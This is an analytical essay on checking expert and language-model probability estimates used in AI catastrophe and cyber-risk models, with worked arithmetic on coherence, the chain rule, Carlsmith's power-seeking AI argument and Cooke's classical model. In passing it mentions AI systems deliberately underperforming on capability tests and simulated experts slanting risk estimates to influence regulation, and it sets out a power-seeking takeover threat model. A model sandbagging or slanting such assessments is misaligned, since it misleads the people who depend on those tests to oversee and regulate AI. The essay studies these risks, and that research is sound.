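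The averages are means, so a minority of high estimates can pull them up. If 90 experts out of 100 say 2% and the other ten say 82%, the mean is 10%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, but the public summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability, as though this were a measured property of the risks. The paper more carefully describes the figures as summaries of belief.

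The experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each average came from between 34 and 163 people. This can make the averages contradict each other even when no individual's ratings do. For example, if a pessimist rates only a narrow risk, at 20%, and an optimist rates only a broader risk that includes it, at 10%, the published averages would break the subset rule.

Finally, the categories overlap, so one disaster might count several times. As the paper acknowledges, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon could belong in either the weapons and cyberattacks category or the dangerous capabilities category.

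If eighteen risk categories each have a 10% chance of turning catastrophic, then on average 1.8 of them will, however the risks are related. Dividing 1.8 by the chance that at least one turns catastrophic gives the average number that do when any does. This average shows how much the risks must overlap or correlate for the estimates to be consistent.

| Chance of at least one catastrophe | Average number of catastrophic categories when there is at least one |
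|---|---|
| 10% | 18 |
| 20% | 9 |
| 50% | 3.6 |
| 85% | 2.1 |

An expert who gave each of the 18 risks a 10% probability but put the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% would be implying that a catastrophe involves nine of them on average. That might be defensible if one event can fall under nine headings, but it would be hard to defend if the risks are separate disasters.

The question for Saeri and colleagues is what probability each expert would give to at least one catastrophe of any kind by September 2030. It should count a single event once and specify whether gradual losses qualify. Their published data already allow part of the check. An expert's overall probability can't be lower than their highest answer for any single risk, so the average of those highest answers is a better floor for the average overall probability than the averages in the paper. For example, if one expert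 gives two risks 30% and 0%, and another gives them 0% and 30%, each risk averages 15%, but each expert's overall probability must be at least 30%.

The published result is compatible with such different overall probabilities that a reader can't tell which one the panel believed, though I would not call it incoherent.

### Odd answers in a panel of nine

Modellers can also look for anomalies in their own panels, and SaferAI's researchers deserve credit for publishing theirs. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on cyberattacks, describes nine cybersecurity experts who estimated how AI would affect ransomware attacks on small companies. For each parameter, the experts considered AI systems able to solve progressively harder tasks from a benchmark. A full set was 50 best guesses per expert, each with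 a range and reasons, so some lapses were to be expected.

One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI. Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave identical estimates at every level of difficulty, which the monotonicity rule allows. This expert may sincerely believe that hacking puzzles have no bearing on the parameter, or may have repeated the same number out of fatigue. The expert's written reasons should show which explanation is right.

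The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's range and the distance from the expert's best guess to the group mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as their best guesses moved further from the mean. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts clearly tended to give wider ranges when they disagreed with the group, while others hardly did.

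The argument for this measure is that people should become less sure when they find that equally informed colleagues disagree. But the experts may not be equally informed. Suppose the true chance of success is 1 in 50. Eight experts who have read the same threat report answer close to 1 in 400, with narrow ranges. A ninth, who has investigated such attacks, answers 1 in 60, also with a narrow range. The measure would make the ninth look overconfident and the other eight look sensible. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the true value.

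A validator who uses the measure should calculate it separately for probabilities and for quantities such as the number of attackers. Ranges and disagreements are both larger for things counted in thousands, so mixing the two kinds could produce a correlation unrelated to the experts' self-knowledge. A low score is a reason to ask an expert about their ranges, not to give the expert less weight.

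### Language models on the panel

Murray and colleagues could manage little more than consulting nine human experts on one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, they used simulated experts, prompting Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 language model, to answer as if it were an expert with each of five invented professional backgrounds. One human specialist looked over the results for implausible values.

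A human panel and a simulated panel both assessed the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. Such gaps compound when a model multiplies its parameters. If the simulated experts' figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per attack were each half the humans', the total damage would be an eighth as large. In the full model, the humans' estimate of the increase in risk was in places more than ten times the simulated one.

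The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the humans did, and broke the monotonicity rule more often. For some parameters they gave a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they were told in the prompt that the system could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have responded to how relevant each task looked, or that its estimates may have reflected the tasks' difficulty more accurately than the paper's ranking. They also point out that the humans saw all the tasks at once, which could have nudged them to give estimates that rose with difficulty.

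In two scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that the AI systems of 2025 had made attacks less damaging overall. This was partly because the simulated experts thought unreliable tools get in the way of skilled attackers, and partly because they gave narrower ranges than the baseline. Suppose the baseline allows for 10, 20 or 120 attackers with equal probability, an average of 50. A simulated expert who raises the middle figure to 25 but narrows the range to 20, 25 or 30 has cut the average in half. A validator who checks only that the best guesses do not fall when AI is added will miss this drop in the average.

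The SaferAI team tested simulated experts before using them widely, and Quarks and colleagues (2025) describe the work in a technical report. Murray and colleagues list the four tests in their methodology paper: whether the model could tell hard hacking tasks from easy ones by their descriptions, whether its estimates of uplift rose with difficulty, whether they moved in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defender better prepared, and whether the trends resembled those of human groups. The model picked up signals of difficulty, and its estimates of risk generally rose with capability. Jackson and colleagues judge that this shows the estimates are internally coherent and plausible in direction, but that nobody has yet shown them to be accurate in absolute terms. Human panels can't settle whether the estimates are accurate, because they disagree among themselves.

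In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) went further by testing simulated panels on questions with known answers. (Fritz also co-wrote the cyberattack paper, so the two projects are not fully independent.) They hid one AI system's success rate on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. Across three benchmarks, the two leading models they tried were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the other systems' mean. The panels' stated ranges were much worse than their point estimates, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

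Those point estimates are impressive, but the panel knew which systems and benchmarks it was judging and had a list of neighbouring results. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation between the estimates and the true values fell from above 0.9 to below zero on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the panel's skill evidently came from knowing how good the named systems were. Experts asked about blacking out a region have no similar list of results to work from.

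They also found that simulated panels agree so readily because personas on the same model give similar answers. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the exchange of views, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points and the gap between models hardly changed. Since five personas on one model are much closer to one opinion than to five, a validator should ask for several underlying models and measure uncertainty by the disagreement between them and the first-round spread.

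The same study has the best worked example of returning a contradiction to a panel. Both simulated panels had estimated ransom payments below the baseline without AI. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay, and that those who do pay $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but the panellists' reasoning showed that four of the five on each panel had misread the briefing. They had started from 30% of that figure, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question and ran it again, and one model's answers then came within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The human whose answer was a third of a baseline may have made a similar mistake, since $165,000 is about a third of $550,000, but that is a guess.

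This kind of repair is much easier with a language model, which can answer the new question without remembering the old one. But a modeller can also misuse this by rewording the question until the answer looks right. In this case there was a clear error to correct. The file should contain every version of the question so that a validator can distinguish a correction from a search for a preferred answer.

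Jackson and colleagues raise a more basic worry, which they call epistemic circularity: the AI system estimating the risk is the same kind of system as those being assessed. It may share their blind spots, and a more capable one might slant its answers because it recognises that they will affect how people regulate such systems. They don't think this rules out simulated experts, given how scarce human experts are, but they want human oversight and a mixture of methods. A validator can at least repeat the questions with models from rival developers and with the name of the assessed system removed. This could show whether a model rates its own maker's product as safer only when it can see the name, but it wouldn't detect a bias that all the models share.

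### What consistency says about accuracy

Researchers can ask a language model thousands of related questions for little money, which makes language models good subjects for research on coherence. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) built a system that generates logically related questions, collects a model's forecasts and measures how badly they conflict by the profit a trader could make from the conflict. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell the forecaster two 60-cent bets, each paying $1 if its candidate wins. The trader collects $1.20, pays out at most $1, and keeps at least 20 cents.

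The researchers then compared these scores with accuracy on questions whose answers had become known, and found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. This gives a validator some reason to prefer more consistent estimators when outcomes are unknown. But the finding comes from ordinary questions about current events, where careful reasoning and good information probably go together. Even a careful reasoner may have no good information about AI catastrophe.

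An expert's probabilities can pass every test in the first table and still be far too high or too low. If an expert's answers about grid attacks pass, dividing each probability of success by ten and adjusting the chances of failure to match produces a set that is just as coherent. A day-long blackout is still less likely than a blackout of any length, ten years are still riskier than five, and stronger AI still helps attackers more than weaker AI. The experts who said 1 in 400 and 1 in 4,000 could therefore both be coherent, even though at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of three or more.

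## Challenging how the judgments are multiplied together

A modeller can compute a badly wrong total from an expert's probabilities even when every one of them is correct. Multiplying them is valid only if each is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened.

### What the product rule needs

The probability that several events all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For three events:

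P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule of probability is exact, however closely the events are linked. Errors arise when experts supply P(C) but the rule uses P(C given A and B).

Suppose an attack on the grid has five steps, and an expert correctly gives each one a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 0.5⁵, or 3.1%. But success may depend mostly on the competence of the grid's operator, which the model leaves out. Say each step works 90% of the time against the careless half of operators and 10% of the time against the careful half. Each step still has a 50% chance on its own, but the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time against careless operators (0.9⁵) and almost never against careful ones (0.1⁵). The average is 29.5%, over nine times the first answer.

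| Step | Chance on its own | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 3.1% | 29.5% |

The last column rises because each success is evidence that the operator is careless. Once the attackers get past step 1, the probability that the operator is careless goes from 50% to 90%, so their chance of getting past step 2 is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%.

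An expert who says 50% for step 4 may have estimated that step on its own, but the multiplication requires its probability given that the first three steps succeeded. To check, a validator can ask for both probabilities, starting with the standalone one. Experts who give the same answer both times may have a reason, but they should be able to explain it. Dependence between steps can also lower the overall probability, for instance if the first step alerts the operator and makes the later ones harder.

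The same arithmetic applies when experts disagree. Suppose one expert gives each of five steps a 90% probability and another gives each 10%. A modeller who averages the two at each step and then multiplies gets 3.1%, while one who multiplies each expert's own answers and then averages gets 29.5%. Murray and colleagues avoid averaging across experts at each step by drawing all the values in each run of their simulation from a single expert.

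Jackson and colleagues note that simpler models of cyber risk often treat their variables as independent or nearly so. The usual alternative is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with conditional probabilities attached. Jackson and colleagues warn that the probabilities for these networks are hard to supply. Five yes-or-no events that each depend on all the earlier ones need 31 probabilities, compared with five if they are independent. Adding just one common cause, as in the example above, takes only 11 numbers, one for the share of careless operators and two for each step.

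### Simplifications in SaferAI's models

A chain describes one route to the harm, and there may be others. Murray and colleagues combine independent routes by subtracting from 1 the chance that all of them fail. For example, two routes with a 1 in 800 chance each give a combined chance of almost exactly 1 in 400. Modellers normally add a "leak" term to cover routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance but set it to zero to keep their first models simple.

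This assumption matters more for rare events. A leak of 1 in 1,000 would hardly change a 50% chance of success, but it would raise a 1 in 400 chance to about 1 in 286, and would raise the expected annual loss from grid attacks from $500 million to $700 million. A validator can ask the experts what share of successful attacks would use a route missing from the model, though their answers will probably be too low. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. When the researchers left out major branches, people moved far too little of the missing probability to "all other problems".

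SaferAI's choice of scenarios also favours kinds of attack that have been common in the past, so it would tend to miss new ones, such as an AI agent attacking self-driving cars with a new sort of computer worm. The researchers think new kinds of attack are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. That is plausible, but a regulator who wanted to use the models for longer would need a new argument.

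The models also account for dependence only partly. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, but the models don't link the chance of success to the number of attackers, although more people would presumably try if success were more likely. In the grid model, suppose that attackers make either one or seven attempts a year, and that each attempt has either a 0.05% or a 0.45% chance of success. The averages are still four attempts and a 0.25% (1 in 400) chance. But if the high values always occur together, and so do the low ones, the average number of successful attacks rises from 0.01 to 0.016 a year, and the expected loss rises to $800 million.

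Hidden capability may be a bigger problem. Estimates of uplift start from tests of what AI systems can do. If the testers fail to bring out a system's full ability, or the system deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause of underestimation" and expect that its probability would outweigh every other parameter if they included it in the models.

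If hidden ability doubles the probability of each of three steps in an attack, the attack becomes eight times as likely. Even a 10% chance of this raises the expected risk by 70%, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.7. A validator who varies one input at a time, as modellers often do when ranking inputs by influence, would miss this effect because the three probabilities would never change together.

### Carlsmith's six premises

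Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) uses a chain of this kind to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith first made the report public in April 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and it has a dozen published reviews. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The AI systems in question would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand how gaining power could help them.

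The table shows Carlsmith's probabilities, those of 12 reviewers, and the May 2023 medians from a group of superforecasters. Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Reviewers | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 10% to over 99% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
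| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10% to 95% | 25% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans | 40% | under 1% to 95% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 0.00002% to over 77% | 1% |

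(The reviewers' ranges leave out one person's answers to the later premises, because he used a shorter version of the argument, and an answer to the last premise that may come from a misreading.)

Carlsmith asks readers to hold his numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and he says his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood. He says his 5% estimate is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. For instance, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for such cases.

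The reviewers' median was just under 3%, but their highest total was more than three million times their lowest. Much of that spread comes from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both, his total would have been about 0.7% instead of 0.00002%.

Two people could also reach similar totals from opposite views, and a validator who compared only the totals would think they agreed. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at about 2%, but Wallace gave 10% to the first premise and 95% to the fourth, while the engineer gave them 90% and 10%. If both became certain of the first premise, that people could build such systems by 2070, Wallace's total would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only about 2.5%.

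We should expect wide disagreement when people multiply six uncertain numbers. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that multiplying many values with independent errors tends to spread the results over orders of magnitude. If each of the six premises is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of about 5.5. If all six errors go the same way, it is off by a factor of 64. Bates concludes in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages are misleading when conditional probabilities are this uncertain, and gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk from out-of-control AI.

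The superforecasters, recruited by the forecasting company Good Judgment, thought dangerous systems were more likely than Carlsmith did, but disaster much less likely. Multiplying their six median estimates gives 0.2%, a fifth of their overall median estimate of 1%, though this gap doesn't show that any individual forecaster's estimates were inconsistent.

The forecasters gave only a 40% chance to the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith considers this mostly an ethical question and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. That seems right, because a model's users should be able to see a value judgment and replace it with their own, rather than have it multiplied into the forecast.

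In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note saying his overall estimate was now above 10%. The note gives no reasons and no new numbers for the premises, so readers can't tell how much the reviews contributed. He had told one reviewer that he was considering changing the fifth premise to allow for more correlation between trillion-dollar damage and full disempowerment. He later lowered his estimate only somewhat in response to the superforecasters' lower figures. He had not found their arguments very persuasive, was unsure how far to trust their numbers on such long-range questions, and had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried.

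Bank regulators expect effective challenge to lead to appropriate changes. The reviews led to little traceable change, although they did show which premises accounted for the disagreement.

### Whether long chains push estimates down

The reviewer who used the shorter version was Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects to the method itself. He argues that people like to look reasonably uncertain, so they give each step a probability near 50%. With n steps, the product drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy.

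Soares's own answers to the three-premise version multiplied to 77% (85% × 95% × 95%), while his quick answers to all six premises multiplied to 69%. He suspected that even 77% was too low.

The best-known example titotal gives is a forecast by Nate Silver, the American election analyst. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages. According to titotal, Silver later acknowledged that this was far too low, and the most likely mistake was ignoring how closely the stages were related. A candidate who has survived the first three is probably stronger than he looked at the start. But titotal also defends splitting forecasts into stages, because the method would have correctly given low chances to earlier outsiders who briefly led the polls and then faded.

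Carlsmith had anticipated much of the objection. He lists the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises are true, and people's reluctance to give very high probabilities, as possible biases in his own method. He replies that some events do require many things to happen, and that a forecaster who uses only one or two premises may hide this. In his exchange with Soares, he gives the example of being struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. If something links the steps, he would make it a separate premise. In Silver's case, that would have meant asking how likely it was that Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

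Carlsmith also reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of steps made no difference, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent between the versions. The three-premise version drops the requirement of strong incentives and so covers extra cases. By the subset rule, its total should be at least as high as the six-premise total, but the unrounded figures are 4.6% for three premises and 5.1% for six. Carlsmith says that small differences like this don't matter in general, and this one is too small to matter in itself, but it shows that the shorter version's estimate doesn't account for the extra cases it was supposed to include.

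Soares also objects that the argument treats catastrophe as the outcome that requires every condition to hold. One could equally say that survival requires enough time, an easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them would give a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replies that survival surely doesn't require all three.

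Eli Lifland, another reviewer, made a related point that is harder to answer. Lifland argued that the premises can lead people to picture one AI system going wrong, but safety may require every developer to avoid the mistake. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 64%.

Max Harms, in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, makes much the same criticism of a philosophy blogger who had reached a low estimate of the risk by multiplying probabilities together.

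The charge is fair against experts who ignore what they would have learned if the earlier steps had happened. It doesn't show that every long chain gives too low an answer, so a validator shouldn't multiply the result by ten to compensate. An expert who gives 90% to the later steps of a chain may be conditioning properly, as in the grid example, or may just want a high total, and a validator can only tell which from the expert's written reasons.

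### Splitting the event two ways

Psychologists have found a bias in the other direction. When people split an event into separate cases and judge each one, their answers tend to add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. In a 1994 study by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, students gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. Splitting unnatural causes in the same way raised the estimate from 32% to 53%. The true figures were about 92% and 8%, so splitting made the first estimate more accurate and the second less accurate.

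A modeller can therefore lower a probability by adding steps that must all happen, or raise it by listing more ways for the event to happen, without anyone being dishonest. The practical remedy is to have two separate groups of experts estimate the same event, one through a chain of steps and the other through a list of cases, and then to explain the gap between their estimates. A single group would probably adjust its second set of answers to match the first, as Carlsmith did.

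Suppose the first group works through an attack that begins with a stolen password and estimates its probability at 1 in 400. The second group lists ways to black out the region and assigns probabilities of 1 in 500 to stolen passwords, 1 in 200 to a compromised supplier, 1 in 500 to an insider and 1 in 1,000 to anything else. If the cases don't overlap, these probabilities add up to 1 in 100, four times the first group's figure.

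The groups nearly agree about passwords, so the validator can rule out a general difference in pessimism and look at the other routes. The validator can then ask the first group to work through the supplier and insider attacks as chains too. If it gives each 1 in 1,000, its total rises to about 1 in 220. The missing routes explain part of the gap, and the rest is mostly a disagreement about suppliers, which somebody can investigate. The second group may have counted attacks that would fail at a later stage, or the first group may have forgotten that a supplier's software often runs at many sites at once.

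If neither group can find a mistake, the validator should ask the modellers to report both totals, which imply expected losses of $900 million and $2 billion a year. Averaging them would hide that the answer depends on how the question is split. Even close agreement would leave some chance that the whole model is wrong, since both groups may have overlooked the same route.

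## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Comparing the experts' answers with one another won't reveal a route to a blackout that the whole panel has overlooked. A validator can still check how well the experts answer questions with known answers.

The best-developed way of using such questions is the classical model, which Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology proposed with two colleagues in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because an analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and checks it against data. Banks, volcanologists and public health bodies have used the method. Colson and Cooke (2018) note in *Expert elicitation* that the US National Academies recommended it in 2017 for work on the social cost of carbon.

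### Ten seeds and four intervals

The experts answer target questions about the numbers that the risk model needs. They also answer seed questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) give an example from a study of food poisoning, in which 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for Salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. Nobody expected the experts to know that, but a specialist in food safety should be able to give a sensible range.

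For every question, seed or target, the expert gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, which divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th percentile and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th percentile, and 5% above the 95th percentile. The vector p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) lists these expected shares.

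The analyst counts how many true values fell in each interval and divides by the number of seeds, N, to get the observed shares, s. Relative information measures how far s has strayed from p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

An empty interval contributes zero. The total is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, the statistic 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 1 and so only three can vary freely. The expert's score is the probability that a draw from that distribution is at least as large as the expert's statistic. Cooke first called this the calibration score and now prefers "statistical accuracy", because engineers thought "calibration" meant adjusting the experts'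 answers.

Suppose expert A's four intervals contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the ten true values. Then I(s, p) is 2 × [0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45)], or 0.0444. Multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of 0.89. The probability of a statistic at least that large is 0.83, which is A's score. Expert B's intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true values lie outside ranges that should have contained nine. B's statistic is 15.0 and the score is about 0.002.

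| True values in each interval | Outside the 90% range | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 (expert A) | 2 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 2 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 (expert B) | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

A's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten seeds, since a true value can't be split between intervals. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, warn against reading much into differences between top scores. They imagine two experts whose answers are identical except for four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. A true value that equals the median counts as falling below it, so being more accurate changes this expert's pattern to 1, 6, 2, 1 and lowers the score from 0.83 to 0.39. Hanea and Nane would treat any score above about 0.05 as good and would not rank experts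 finely beyond that.

The classical model gives the expert with the 2, 3, 3, 2 pattern a score of 0.10, which passes at the 0.05 level. But if the expert's 90% ranges are right, the chance of four or more misses in ten is only about 0.01. The chi-squared distribution is a rough approximation with so few questions, so a validator has good reason to count the misses as well.

### Turning scores into weights

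An expert could score well by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The classical model therefore also measures how concentrated each expert's answers are. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' percentiles, and the true value if there is one, and extends it by 10% at each end. The analyst then spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of the four intervals. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the whole range that the intervals take up, the information score for that question is

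p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

and the expert's overall information score is the average over the seeds. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the analyst does the same on a logarithmic scale.

On a scale from 0 to 100, answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55. Halving the width of the range, with answers of 40, 50 and 60, roughly doubles the score to about 1.15. Answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, even though their range is three times as wide as the one from 40 to 60, because the expert has put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

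An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. Suppose A's information score is 0.55, and a third expert, C, has the 1, 6, 2, 1 pattern and an information score of 1.15. A's combined score is 0.83 × 0.55 = 0.46 and C's is 0.39 × 1.15 = 0.45, so they get about half the weight each. B is far more confident than either, with an information score of 2, but B's weight is zero if the cut-off is 0.05. Even with no cut-off, B's combined score would be 0.004 and B's weight about 0.4%. Confidence can't make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores within a panel often differ by several orders of magnitude, while information scores often differ by a factor of only about three.

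The result is a weighted average of the experts' distributions, which is only one of the possible ways to pool them.

In practice, analysts choose the cut-off that performs best instead of fixing it at 0.05. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, describe trying each possible cut-off, scoring the resulting average on the seeds as if it were another expert, and keeping the one with the best score. In 15 of the 45 studies they review, this gave a single expert all the weight. They advise analysts to tell worried sponsors that zero weight doesn't mean zero value, because other experts have already contributed what the excluded expert knows. That may be true when a whole profession has studied the quantity, but it is a much bigger assumption on an AI panel where only two people understand how grid operators restore power.

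The cut-off also ensures that, over a large number of questions, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether experts also have a reason to be honest about each question separately. On a short test, they may not have one. An expert who gave enormous ranges for ten seeds, all containing the true value, would score at most 0.55 for accuracy. The same expert could score 0.83 by deliberately setting one range too high and another too low.

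Other scoring rules reward honesty question by question, but Cooke rejects them for this purpose. In his example, two forecasters each give probabilities of rain from 5% to 95% for 1,000 days. One is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days given 5%, and so on. For the other, it never rains on the days given less than 50% and always rains on the rest. The quadratic score, a standard rule of this kind, gives the second forecaster the better score, 0.835 to 0.665. Cooke regards that as a defect because the second forecaster's probabilities are badly calibrated. Somebody deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still prefer the second forecaster, but a risk model multiplies the stated probabilities, so Cooke's preference makes more sense for a validator.

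### Most experts fail

Between 2006 and March 2015, organisations commissioned 33 independent studies that used the classical model, on subjects from invasive fish to ice sheets. Colson and Cooke (2018) report that fewer than a third of the experts in these studies were statistically accurate. By 2020 the collection had grown to 49 studies and 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy. In older studies, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05.

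This may be the most useful finding in the literature for a validator. The experts were specialists answering questions about their own fields, after someone had checked their credentials and usually given them some training in probability. Without evidence to the contrary, a validator should assume that many members of an unscored AI panel have also given 90% ranges that would contain the true value less than 90% of the time.

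Combined expert judgments scored far better. Hanea and Nane looked at 222 combined distributions, a third of them equal-weight averages, from 74 studies. Only 6.7% of the distributions scored below 0.05. Averaging produces wider ranges when experts disagree, which corrects some of their overconfidence.

Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies, and its score was typically 3.4 times as high. But the analysts had chosen the weights and the cut-off to do well on the same seed questions used for this comparison, so the result is weak evidence that performance weighting would do better on other questions.

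### Testing the weights on fresh questions

The ideal test would compare the experts' answers to the target questions with the true answers, but these are seldom known, so Clemen used the seed questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would do at least this well 21% of the time.

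Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing seeds one at a time is unfair to performance weighting, because the experts who did badly on the removed seed gain weight just before the combined forecast is tested on it. He later illustrated this with a coin that lands heads five times and tails five times. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. If their weights depend on how well they fit the record, they get equal weight, and the combined forecast is a correct 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who said 80% fits the remaining nine tosses four times as well as the other, so the combined forecast of heads rises to 68% before it is tested on that tail. Likewise, removing a head lowers the forecast of heads to 32% before it is tested on that head. Over the ten tosses, the performance-weighted forecast gets a likelihood about a hundredth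 of what the correct 50% forecast would get.

The objection is sound, and Cooke's alternative was to split the seeds in half, set the weights on one half and test them on the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of 26 such comparisons. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of the seeds to set the weights and averaged over all the ways of choosing them. Performance weighting then had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. In the 2020 collection, it did better in 42 of 49.

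Performance weighting also has an advantage on fresh questions, but a smaller one. The typical ratio between the combined scores fell from 3.4 to about 1.4. Equal weighting did better on accuracy alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43 in the 49 studies. Performance weighting had the higher combined score because its ranges were much narrower.

Cooke and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, since even a perfectly accurate expert would average about 0.5. They are right for many purposes, but someone validating a catastrophe model might disagree. The upper ends of the ranges often account for most of the expected harm, so making the ranges too narrow is more dangerous than leaving them too wide. The accuracy figures are also less reassuring than they look. If a study has ten seed questions and uses 80% of them to set the weights, only two remain for the test. An expert whose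 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time would still have ranges that contain both answers 36% of the time.

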